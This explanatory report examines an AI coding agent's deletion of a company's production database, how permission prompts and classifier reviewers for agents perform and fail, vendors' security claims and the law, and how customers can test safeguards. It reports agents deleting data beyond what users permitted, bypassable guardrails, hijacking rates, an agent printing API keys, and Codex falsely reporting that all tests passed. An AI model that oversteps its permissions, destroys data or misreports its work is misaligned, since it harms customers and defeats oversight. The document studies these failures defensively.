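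Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

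The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a developer about to change her own company's database would presumably look harder. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with its classifier. Still, fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Asking less often would help, but the request also has to make clear what is at stake. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when a question is about the work as a whole.

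Frequent permission requests also lead people to switch the safeguard off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which in practice lets the agent run almost anything.

### Models that review other models

Both companies now offer a second model that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into approving an action. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them.

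In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

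Later results were better. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran each of 72 hijacking scenarios ten times against agents protected by the classifier and never succeeded. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if the 720 attempts were independent, or about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

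OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. It also caught 99.3% of hijackings that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but only 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, according to a footnote. The lower figure is more relevant to a company in PocketOS's position. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

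Independent testers got much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The products' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the task permitted. The tasks were deliberately vague. In one, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files but doesn't mention that it may delete only her own. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that wasn't in the request or anything else the agent had read.

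Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, vague request | Forbidden actions approved, rules stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Permitted actions blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

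The reviewers can't fairly be blamed for breaking rules they were never given, but customers often write vague requests. The remaining errors are more worrying. In one run, the Codex reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized and approved 16 of them anyway, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

Neither vendor presents its reviewer as an enforced control. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to become "a source of deterministic guarantees". Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people did far worse than the classifier in its own experiment. This advice makes sense only if the person reviews a few such changes carefully. Using a token without permission to make the change would be safer than relying on either the person or the classifier.

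### Rules written in code

Software engineers have long put rules into the program that carries out an action. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls these rules symbolic guardrails when they apply to AI agents. For example, an airline's cancellation tool can compare the customer's identity with the name on the ticket and refuse to cancel if they differ.

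Code can enforce a rule only if the rule is stated precisely. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no rules. Another 24% gave it only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only seven stated rules precisely enough to check. Much of the research on safe agents therefore measures whether a model guesses what its testers wanted, which is of limited use to a company with a definite list of forbidden actions.

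The researchers then examined the rules for three agents, which handled airline bookings, operated a car's functions by voice and managed medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. The medical rules are the weakest part of this evidence, because language models wrote them for the study.

In the experiment, every agent had the full rules in its prompt. On the airline tasks, an agent using GPT-4o broke at least one rule that could be written as code in 52% of runs. With GPT-5, a stronger model, this fell to 20%, although the researchers could not classify another 10% of those runs. When code enforced these rules, violations fell to zero for both models. The design guaranteed this result, because the code rejected exactly the actions that the researchers counted as violations. Both models are now well out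 of date.

The agents' success rates held steady or rose, although engineers often worry that strict checks will stop an agent from finishing its task. On the airline tasks, the rate went from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% with GPT-5, but neither increase is statistically significant on 50 tasks. The increases for the car assistant, from 59% to 72%, and the medical agent, from 59% to 67%, are significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from the error message why its action was blocked, then try a permitted route instead of finishing with the wrong result.

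Four kinds of rule were hard to enforce in code. Some set the agent's tone, such as requiring a medical assistant to stay neutral. Others forbade the agent to make up information, told it to follow a set procedure in conversation, or required common sense. An airline agent may be told to offer compensation only when the customer "explicitly" asks for it, but no simple check can decide what counts as asking. An engineer could make the tool wait until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but this would frustrate customers who used other words.

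The agents in this experiment had a small set of tools with known effects. A coding agent with a shell has an almost unlimited set of tools, and Hong and colleagues found no benchmark for such general-purpose agents that stated checkable rules for all tasks. But the rule PocketOS needed, "This token may not delete a production volume," is easy to check because it specifies an operation and a resource, both of which the host's servers can verify.

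### Whether better models will make enforcement unnecessary

The case for relying on better models is stronger than it was a year ago. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on the three coding agents with the rules stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. In the Trajectory Labs test, hijacking attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, even without the classifier. If models keep improving at this rate, clearly written rules may become almost as effective as enforced controls, without the trouble of configuring them.

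Even with no failures in 384 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8% per task. At that rate, at least one failure would be almost certain over 1,000 independent tasks. The runs were also easier than real work. There was no attacker, and the stated rules were complete because Yang and colleagues derived them from the benchmark's answer key.

A more capable model also cannot apply a rule it has not been given. Yang and colleagues replaced the reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code with stronger models from the same companies, and the stronger models approved slightly more of the forbidden actions in the vague tasks. With a stronger model in Claude Code, these approvals fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to complete its reviews and the harness treats a refusal as a block. This setup also blocked many more legitimate actions.

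Capability does not reliably protect against hijacking either. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack. Some companies' stronger models resisted attacks better than their weaker ones, but the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than general ability.

As models improve, companies give them longer tasks and more access. If the failure rate per risky moment falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 while the number of risky moments grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the chance of at least one failure stays at about 63%.

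The argument from better models is largely right for rules that code cannot express, because the model's judgement is the main protection available. It is much less convincing for a rule against deleting a production database, which is easy to state and easy for a server to check. Careful employers limit what their employees' accounts can do, so limits on agents would still make sense even if agents one day deserve the same permissions as employees, as Trębacz and colleagues hope.

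## What a security claim asserts, and when the law holds a vendor to it

According to Crane, Cursor's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" and claimed that they "can stop" an agent's commands and tool calls when these might change or wipe out a live system. PocketOS's agent then destroyed a production database with one shell command. Whether Cursor broke a promise depends on exactly what it had promised.

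A security claim is a vendor's statement, in marketing, documentation or a contract, about what its safeguards do. It can answer up to five questions:

- Does the safeguard exist?
- Which actions, environments and routes does it cover?
- Is it on by default, or must the customer configure it or pay extra for it?
- How often does it work?
- Who bears the loss when it fails?

Cursor's sentence about guardrails answers only the first two. The coverage is broad and, read literally, includes the command that deleted PocketOS's volume. But "can stop" doesn't specify a rate, and would be true of a filter that stopped one destructive command in a hundred. The sentence, as Crane quotes it, also doesn't specify whether the guardrails are switched on.

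### Cursor's wording

Crane doesn't name the feature behind the phrase. The closest match is probably hooks, small programs that run before or after each step the agent takes. Cursor's *Hooks* lists gating "risky operations" among their uses. In May 2026, about two weeks after the deletion, Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* suggested using them to block DROP, the standard database command for deleting a table. If Cursor meant hooks, PocketOS would have had to write or install one first. A hook that looked for the word DROP would also have missed the request to Railway, which didn't contain that word.

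Cursor made a much firmer claim on the same page, that by default it requires the user's approval before running any terminal command. Nothing Crane has published settles whether someone approved the command that PocketOS's agent ran, or whether PocketOS had turned on automatic execution. If someone approved it, the safeguard worked as described and that person missed the danger. If automatic execution was on, PocketOS had turned the safeguard off. Cursor broke its promise only if approval was required and the command ran without a prompt.

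The claim about Cursor's Plan Mode is easier to judge. As Crane describes the marketing, Plan Mode restricts the agent to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. That implies the restriction always holds, so one counterexample refutes the claim, and the December 2025 bug was one. In Cursor's defence, all software has bugs, and an employee publicly acknowledged this one. Crane doesn't say that PocketOS was using Plan Mode when it lost its data.

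The product has since changed, and Anysphere now calls it Grok Build. On 29 May 2026, five weeks after the deletion, a mode called Auto-review became the recommended default. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier judges the rest. The classifier can let a command through without human approval, and Cursor warns that it "can make mistakes" in both directions.

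PocketOS's request would probably reach that classifier today, because the sandbox only allows network connections to listed domains and Railway's API is not on Cursor's built-in list. The classifier runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with Anthropic's Haiku as the fallback. It might well recognise a command containing "volumeDelete" as dangerous, but Cursor gives no error rate in the feature's documentation, so a customer can't estimate how often it would.

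Cursor warns plainly about the limits of its guardrails. In June 2026, Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks changes to developer documentation, recorded in its entry *Cursor Docs* that the company had revised several pages to call allowlists and the classifier best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries. *Auto-review Run Mode*, the announcement on Cursor's forum, describes the mode as "best-effort convenience" and advises anyone who wants strict control to use an allowlist and approve calls personally. The current version of Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* adds that written rules are "suggestions, not guarantees" and that no security boundary separates the agent from the user's own account. A customer who had read these warnings would not expect much from the guardrails alone.

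Cursor's pages contradict each other. *Agent Security* still says that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, so someone who read only that page would believe that a person sees every command. *LLM Safety and Controls* names both manual approval and Auto-review as the default, a few paragraphs apart. It also lists restrictions on terminal commands under "hard boundaries", then describes the allowlist, one of those restrictions, as "best-effort, not a security boundary".

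Even a customer who had chosen a stricter mode could lose it. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained about an "Enable Auto-review" box that Cursor had already ticked. Clicking "Run" without unticking it switched the user to Auto-review from then on. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, conceded that this "isn't clear enough on consent", but added that Auto-review still checks risky commands.

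### Railway's wording

Railway's *Backups* describes a feature that enables "data recovery for all content stored in volumes". That wording covers every kind of data but doesn't specify which causes of loss are covered, and the cause is what mattered to PocketOS. The caveats at the bottom of the page include a warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Users must also make backups manually or schedule them, and a manual backup can't exceed half the volume's capacity unless the customer asks for a higher limit.

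Crane called the word "backups" misleading. In reply, Abdelwahab pointed to Railway's separate off-site copies, which he describes as protection against hardware failure, natural disasters and the loss of a data centre. He doesn't mention deletion by a customer or an agent, or say how quickly a customer would get the data back. Railway also provides its databases without a service-level agreement (a contractual commitment on performance) unless a customer arranges one with the sales team. So although these copies apparently saved PocketOS, Railway had not promised them for that kind of deletion.

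Railway's claims about its MCP servers have shifted. In early 2026, Railway described its first, experimental server as having no destructive actions "by design". If accurate, that was a strong claim, because an agent can't call a tool that the server doesn't offer. In April, Abdelwahab wrote that the newer server has a predefined set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". By May, Railway was marking three of that server's tools as destructive.

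Railway now offers many more tools, including ones that delete a backup, restore a database to an earlier time, or pass a request in ordinary English to Railway's own AI agent. A version of the server that runs on the customer's computer can remove a volume. It first returns a preview and then requires the setting "confirm: true", but that setting is part of the tool call, so the model could presumably supply it unless the customer's program asks a person first.

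Abdelwahab may have meant only that an agent using the server cannot call arbitrary API operations. That narrower claim is defensible, but it doesn't cover what PocketOS's agent did, because that agent didn't go through the server.

Two other statements by Railway sounded more relevant to PocketOS than they were. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had "evals" for this, meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. The tests that Abdelwahab describes are for Railway's own assistant, so they would not have caught a request from Cursor's agent. In the title of his article, Abdelwahab promises that guardrails will fix the problem, and the article also mentions a Railway feature called Guardrails. When he wrote, that feature let administrators block only the creation of public web addresses and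 public network connections, not deletion.

### Four kinds of gap

A safeguard can fall short of its description because it is missing, is optional, can be bypassed, or covers only one of several routes. The type of gap matters to a customer because each needs a different fix.

When a product lacks a safeguard, only the vendor can add it. In April 2026, Railway had no undo period for volumes deleted through its API, and PocketOS had no setting that would have created one.

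A safeguard that can be bypassed needs a second control to back it up. Cursor warns that "determined agents or prompt injection" might get around its allowlist, and recommends combining the allowlist with hooks.

When a safeguard is optional, a customer who notices the gap can close it. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* recommends setting a company-wide policy on run modes and distributing hooks to the whole team, but says that most such enforcement features are part of the Enterprise plan. A small company like PocketOS might not be on that plan. Under what Cursor calls "shared responsibility", Cursor secures the platform and customers decide how to configure it. This division is fair if customers know which parts they are responsible for.

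Safeguards that cover only one route are the easiest to misjudge, because they work whenever the customer tries the obvious route. In *Agent Security*, Cursor tells users to list files in .cursorignore to "block agent access" to them. But the company's hardening guide warns that the list can't stop terminal commands and MCP tools from reading those files. If PocketOS had listed the file containing its Railway token, Cursor's file-reading tool would not have opened it, but the agent could still have printed its contents with a shell command.

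External-File Protection has, or had, a similar gap. Cursor says it prevents the agent from automatically changing or deleting files outside the project folder. In *Critical incident*, a user reported that the agent had deleted a local Documents folder. The reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, explained that the protection limits the file editing and writing tools but does not apply to terminal commands such as rm, which deletes files. Cursor's separate File-Deletion Protection does cover rm, according to its current documentation, but neither feature would have protected a volume on Railway's servers.

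Since 1 October 2026, Cursor has offered a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads anything outside the project folder. On macOS and Linux, the setting also applies to shell commands in the sandbox. By default, the agent can still read files outside the folder without approval.

### What vendors disclose

Cursor and Railway at least publish enough for an outsider to find the contradictions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of what agent vendors disclose. It documents 30 agents using public information available on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to act with little supervision, handle general tasks, be publicly available, and either attract wide interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, had a second person check every entry, and gave the companies four weeks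 to correct mistakes. Only four companies made substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found no published results of the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, no information about third-party testing for 23, and no documented guardrails for 9. Another 9 had a documented sandbox or other isolated environment. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, eight for each agent, 135 were empty. Agents that businesses use to automate workflows had the largest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

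These figures measure disclosure, not safety. The researchers did not test the agents. They entered "None found" where they saw no public information and reserved "None" for a confirmed absence. A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, perhaps because details would help attackers or because its customers receive them under a confidentiality agreement. Conversely, a documented guardrail may not work. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tested its agents for weaknesses, but it does not publish the method or the results.

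The index is also almost a year old, and it leaves out products that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot. Some vendors have become more open since. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published failure rates for the models that review their coding agents' actions, the kind of information that was missing for most products in the index.

Customers can't easily test Cursor's safeguards themselves. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* forbid users to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate" the service, and so does its *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for businesses. Both allow customers to share benchmark results only with everything needed to repeat the tests. There are good reasons to stop strangers from attacking a live service, but a user who wanted to measure how often Cursor's classifier misses a dangerous command would first have to work out whether the test counts as probing.

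### Deception under US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. Small businesses can be victims of deception too. If a company addresses a claim to a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

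That last rule helps Cursor somewhat, because a professional developer should understand "best-effort" and may be expected to read technical documentation. It helps less with defaults, because a careful developer would find two different answers on Cursor's pages.

The law distinguishes factual claims from puffery, the exaggerated or vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes literally. Cursor's statement that it requires approval before any terminal command is a factual claim that anyone with the product can quickly check. Its statement that built-in approvals and hooks "provide sufficient control" for most enterprises is closer to opinion, although a customer could fairly ask what it is based on. Abdelwahab's remark about rogue agents is somewhere in between, because "go rogue" is vague but "not possible" is a definite claim, and he gives a technical reason for it.

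The law may hold a vendor to a false claim even if a warning appears elsewhere. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives, and has long held that fine print cannot reverse what a headline plainly promises. Advertising an agent that "can't touch production" would therefore be risky even if the documentation explained the exceptions. Railway's wording on backups is harder to challenge because the claim and the caveat are on the same page.

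A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This requirement, called substantiation, means that an untested claim can be unlawful even if nobody can show it is false. How much evidence the company needs depends on the product, the claim and the harm if the claim is wrong. If a company says tests prove something, it must have those tests. A vendor that advertises that its agent blocks destructive commands should therefore have tested the agent against a good range of them, including deletions sent through another company's API.

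The FTC has applied these rules to security promises for years. In 2020 it alleged that the video-call company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which only a call's participants can decrypt, while keeping keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. Zoom did encrypt the calls, but the alleged deception was about what the encryption covered, much as with a guardrail that exists but misses a route. Zoom settled without paying any money and agreed to a security programme with regular outside assessments. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement did nothing for the customers Zoom had misled.

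GoDaddy, one of the largest web hosting companies, is a closer parallel to Railway. In January 2025 the FTC alleged that GoDaddy had promised reasonable security while failing to take basic steps such as tracking software updates, monitoring for threats and requiring more than a password for access. Intruders broke into its hosting systems several times between 2019 and 2022. Many of its customers were small businesses. The final order, in May 2025, again imposed a security programme and outside assessments but no fine.

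Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so a misled customer cannot sue under it. The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also made it much harder for the agency to recover money for victims. The FTC's usual remedy is an order governing the company's future conduct, with penalties if the company violates it.

The FTC became less willing to regulate AI tools themselves in 2025, but it kept pursuing false claims about them. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI development. In August 2025 it had completed a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. That month it also sued Air AI over claims that its software could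 replace human sales staff. So at the start of 2026 the FTC was treating claims about AI products like claims about any other product. A vendor that publishes a success rate for a safeguard therefore needs evidence for it, while a vendor that publishes no rate has less to prove.

States have their own deception laws, many modelled on section 5, and these often allow penalties for a first violation. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

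The harms alleged in those suits, including delusions and suicide, are very different from a lost database, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. But the suits may help settle when a general assurance of safety counts as a factual claim. If courts find that "safe" is specific enough to be false, agent vendors will need to be more careful about calling their products safe for production. If courts treat it as puffery, vendors will have a reason to prefer vague words to precise ones.

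### What the contract leaves

A company that has lost its data usually wants compensation more than an order about future advertising, and whether it can get compensation depends mostly on its contracts. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. The public doesn't know which contracts PocketOS had, and both Anysphere and Railway can change their terms, so the current versions show only roughly which terms would apply to PocketOS.

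Anysphere's standard terms provide the service "as is", without any promise about its quality. The company specifically declines to promise that the service will be secure. A user who turns on automatic execution accepts all its risks, including data loss. If Anysphere is liable anyway, it owes at most the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, so a user paying $20 a month could recover no more than $120. Much of this predates the PocketOS deletion. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reported in June 2025 that Cursor's terms had begun to put the risk of using the AI's suggestions on users.

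The agreement for businesses is more generous in one respect, because Anysphere warrants that the service will perform "substantially in accordance with the Documentation". An unqualified statement in the documentation, such as the one about approval by default, therefore widens the warranty, while a "best-effort" warning narrows it. Statements elsewhere count for much less, because the agreement replaces all earlier "representations, whether written or oral". A sentence about "Destructive Guardrails" would help a business customer more in the documentation, where Crane says he found it, than in an advertisement.

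A customer who proved a breach would still recover little money. The agreement excludes liability for lost data, revenue or profits, and caps liability for everything else at the previous 12 months' fees. A customer paying $400 a month could recover at most $4,800. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the exclusion for lost data is in a separate clause with no such exception. That clause applies only as far as the law permits, so it is uncertain how much of the exclusion a court would enforce after serious misconduct.

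Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* makes customers responsible for their own backups and states that the service is not meant to be the only place they keep their data. Railway promises commercially reasonable safeguards against unauthorised access and alteration. If it falls short, it has 30 days after a written complaint to correct the problem or present an acceptable plan. If it does neither, the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" is to end the contract, so the customer can't collect damages for that failure. Smaller customers are usually on Railway's standard terms, which also limit its warranties and cap damages.

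Vendors have a reasonable case for such limits. A $20 monthly subscription is too little to fund insurance for a business worth millions, and the vendor does not know which databases the customer's agent can reach or whether the customer keeps backups. Without caps, vendors would have to charge far more or refuse to let agents access production systems. But the same clauses also mean that a vendor has little to lose when its description of a safeguard is wrong.

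The terms of Anysphere's contracts, which are under Texas law, may not block every claim. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011) that a standard clause replacing earlier statements does not by itself prevent a customer from arguing that it signed because of a lie. Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act also lets many smaller businesses sue over false descriptions of goods and services, and it restricts waivers of that right. The customer would still have to show that it relied on the false statement, or at least that the statement caused the loss. That would be difficult for someone in Crane's position, because Cursor's documentation contained warnings and the deletion also depended on a token and a missing backup that had nothing to do with Cursor.

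### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law is about to remove some of these obstacles, mainly for private individuals. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to implement through national laws, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a vendor's servers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In some cases courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

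A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product. Promoting its guardrails could therefore count against a vendor by raising the level of safety that buyers are entitled to expect. Manufacturers cannot exclude or limit their liability under the directive by contract, so an "as is" clause or a $100 cap would not affect such a claim.

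For the first time, the directive lists the destruction or corruption of data as damage. But it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim. If the victim can restore the data at no cost, for example from a backup, there may be no loss to compensate.

If an agent sold after that date deletes a family's photographs from a home server in Germany, the family could have a claim against the vendor, regardless of the terms of service. The developer whose personal website Claude Opus 5 erased in July would have a less certain case even under the new rules, because any professional use of the data would rule out the claim, and a court might not find a defect in an agent that had permission to change the live database. Older products remain under the old rules unless a substantial modification makes them count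 as new. Lawyers will probably argue about when that happens for agents that change every few weeks.

A European company in PocketOS's position would get nothing from the directive, because it is a business and its bookings are professional data. The people who arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars would get nothing either, because a missing reservation, though inconvenient and perhaps expensive, is not injury, damage to property or the loss of their own data.

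## How a customer can test a vendor's claims

Contracts usually leave the customer with most of the loss if an agent deletes data, so a company has good reason to check a vendor's claims before giving an agent access to live data, and it can do much of the checking itself. But a claim such as "the agent cannot delete production data" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify the agent's settings, the credentials it can access, or whether data counts as deleted if the provider can still restore it.

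### Writing a claim that can fail

A company set up like PocketOS, with a database on Railway and Cursor on its developers' laptops, could test this version of the claim: no command sent from a developer's laptop, using any credential stored there, can remove a particular booking from the production database or its backups. If someone sends such a command and the booking disappears, the claim is false.

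The company then lists the routes by which an agent could delete the booking:

| Route | What the tester attempts | What might refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tool | Delete a backup through Railway's MCP server | A confirmation prompt in Cursor, or the user's role at Railway |
| Command line | Delete the volume with Railway's command-line program | Cursor's run mode, or the user's role at Railway |
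| Raw interface | Send volumeDelete to Railway's API with each token on the laptop | The token's permissions |
| Database command | Log in with the database's own password and drop a table | The database user's permissions |

The database checks its own passwords, so limiting Railway's tokens does not block the last route. The command line is easy to overlook because the agent may not need a token file to use it. By default, Railway's MCP server connects through the command-line program and reuses the developer's login. An agent that can run shell commands could presumably use that login directly.

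The company should also try operations that may not look like data deletion, such as wiping the volume, deleting the service that uses it, and restoring an old backup over newer data. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of six coding agents and found cases where an agent could carry out a forbidden operation through a tool or command that the safeguard allowed. The paper advises vendors to test these paths too.

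### Building a disposable copy

The tests require a disposable copy of the production system, filled with invented customers and bookings. The copy should be in a separate account, because a token with account-wide access could delete the real database if the tester made a mistake. It should also be on the same paid plan as the real system, since protections can vary by plan. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, for example, a customer posting as danniel-porto said their plan did not allow backups.

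Duplicating the production environment within the same account is quicker, but the duplicate may contain live passwords. Railway's *Lock Down a Production Railway Project* explains that duplicated environments omit "sealed" variables, which are secrets that nobody can read back. This suggests that Railway copies the unsealed ones.

Careful testers can also expose secrets by accident. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran four coding agents in closed containers with a mock service. The test software left API keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them, and in one run an agent printed all four.

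### Attempting the deletion

The tester should first try each deletion by hand, using the credentials the agent would have. If the agent went first and its model refused to send the request, the company would not learn whether Railway's servers would have accepted it.

A refusal can also be misleading, because the server may have rejected the request over a mistyped volume ID or an expired token. The tester should therefore send the same request with a token that does have permission and confirm that this request deletes the volume. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar precaution in software for testing agents under security restrictions. The software checks before each run that every restriction is active, and does not start the run if one isn't.

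In the second round, the agent makes the attempts. A good test recreates the situation at PocketOS by giving the agent a routine task and a login that doesn't work, with a more powerful token in a file nearby. Dhuri used traps of this kind, including an expired credential next to a token with broad access. Asking the agent outright to delete the database would be a poor test, because a classifier like Anthropic's treats the user's request as authorization. It might allow a deletion the user asked for and block the same deletion if it were the agent's own idea.

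For each attempt, the company records whether the model, Cursor, a person or a server stopped it. If the model declined, an advisory safeguard worked once. If Railway's server refused the token, the company has found an enforced control on that route.

The tester also has to look at the data itself, because replies can be wrong. A Railway customer reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the command-line program and the API both confirmed a deletion, yet the volume was still there and Railway kept charging for it. The 48-hour undo period might explain this, so it is worth checking again after it ends. In danniel-porto's case, the agent said it had erased a production volume, but according to Railway's automated reply, the customer's screenshots showed the change as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect.

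Dhuri based every verdict on records that the agents could not change, such as the mock service's log. This was useful because an agent's own report could be misleading. In 11 of the 36 steps in which OpenAI's Codex had a page of written rules to follow, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but it had failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests.

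### What the test would probably find at Railway

Railway's documentation and its customers' reports suggest that, in a test in December 2026, all three ordinary types of token would probably be able to delete the volume, and the company could undo the deletion for 48 hours. The claim that the agent cannot delete production data would therefore fail. A narrower claim, that the agent cannot permanently erase the data through volumeDelete within 48 hours, would probably pass. A claim that the agent cannot cause permanent data loss by any method would fail if the agent could wipe the volume and the company had no backups elsewhere.

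A token from a view-only account should fail to delete anything. According to Railway's guide, accounts with the Editor role can deploy software and change a project's settings but cannot do "destructive actions like deleting services or the project". The guide doesn't mention deleting or wiping a volume, so it is harder to predict whether an Editor's token could do either, but a tester could find out in a few minutes.

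An even shorter test would have shown PocketOS that its token for managing domains could also delete volumes. Someone there could have used that token to send volumeDelete for an empty spare volume, and Railway would have deleted the volume.

### How many attempts are enough

A customer can test an enforced control with only a few attempts. A server that checks a token's permissions runs ordinary code, which should give the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating the request mainly guards against the tester's own mistakes. But the result covers only the access routes tested. Repeated refusals by Railway's API, for example, would not show what the agent could do with the database's password.

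A probabilistic safeguard needs many more attempts, because it can work ten times and fail on the eleventh. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. Ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. After 300 clean trials, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. The 3/n rule applies only if there are no failures. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

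Showing that a safeguard fails no more than once in 100,000 risky moments, the rate needed for a long series of tasks, would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which no ordinary customer will run. But a company can check in an afternoon whether its tokens can delete the production database, which is a good practical reason to rely on permissions to prevent that deletion.

A trial also counts only if the agent attempts the forbidden action. Dhuri ran three agents for a total of 90 steps with a gate, a simple filter with no AI model, between them and the mock service. The agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in five steps, and the gate blocked them each time. At that rate, a company would need about 5,400 steps to see 300 attempts. All five attempts came from one agent, so the other two provided no evidence about whether the gate worked.

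Dhuri mainly wanted to know whether a page of written rules would make agents less likely to cross a boundary. Agents attempted to cross one three times without the rules and twice with them. Dhuri rightly drew no conclusion from this, because there were only 15 runs per condition at each boundary. A customer who tries an agent a few times before and after adding an instruction will learn even less.

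The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, about a third of its miss rate on real cases of overstepping. The synthetic test was larger, so its estimate is more precise, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier misses real overstepping. A company worried about deletions should test deletions, using requests worded the way its own developers write them. It should not count ten runs of the same scenario as ten independent trials.

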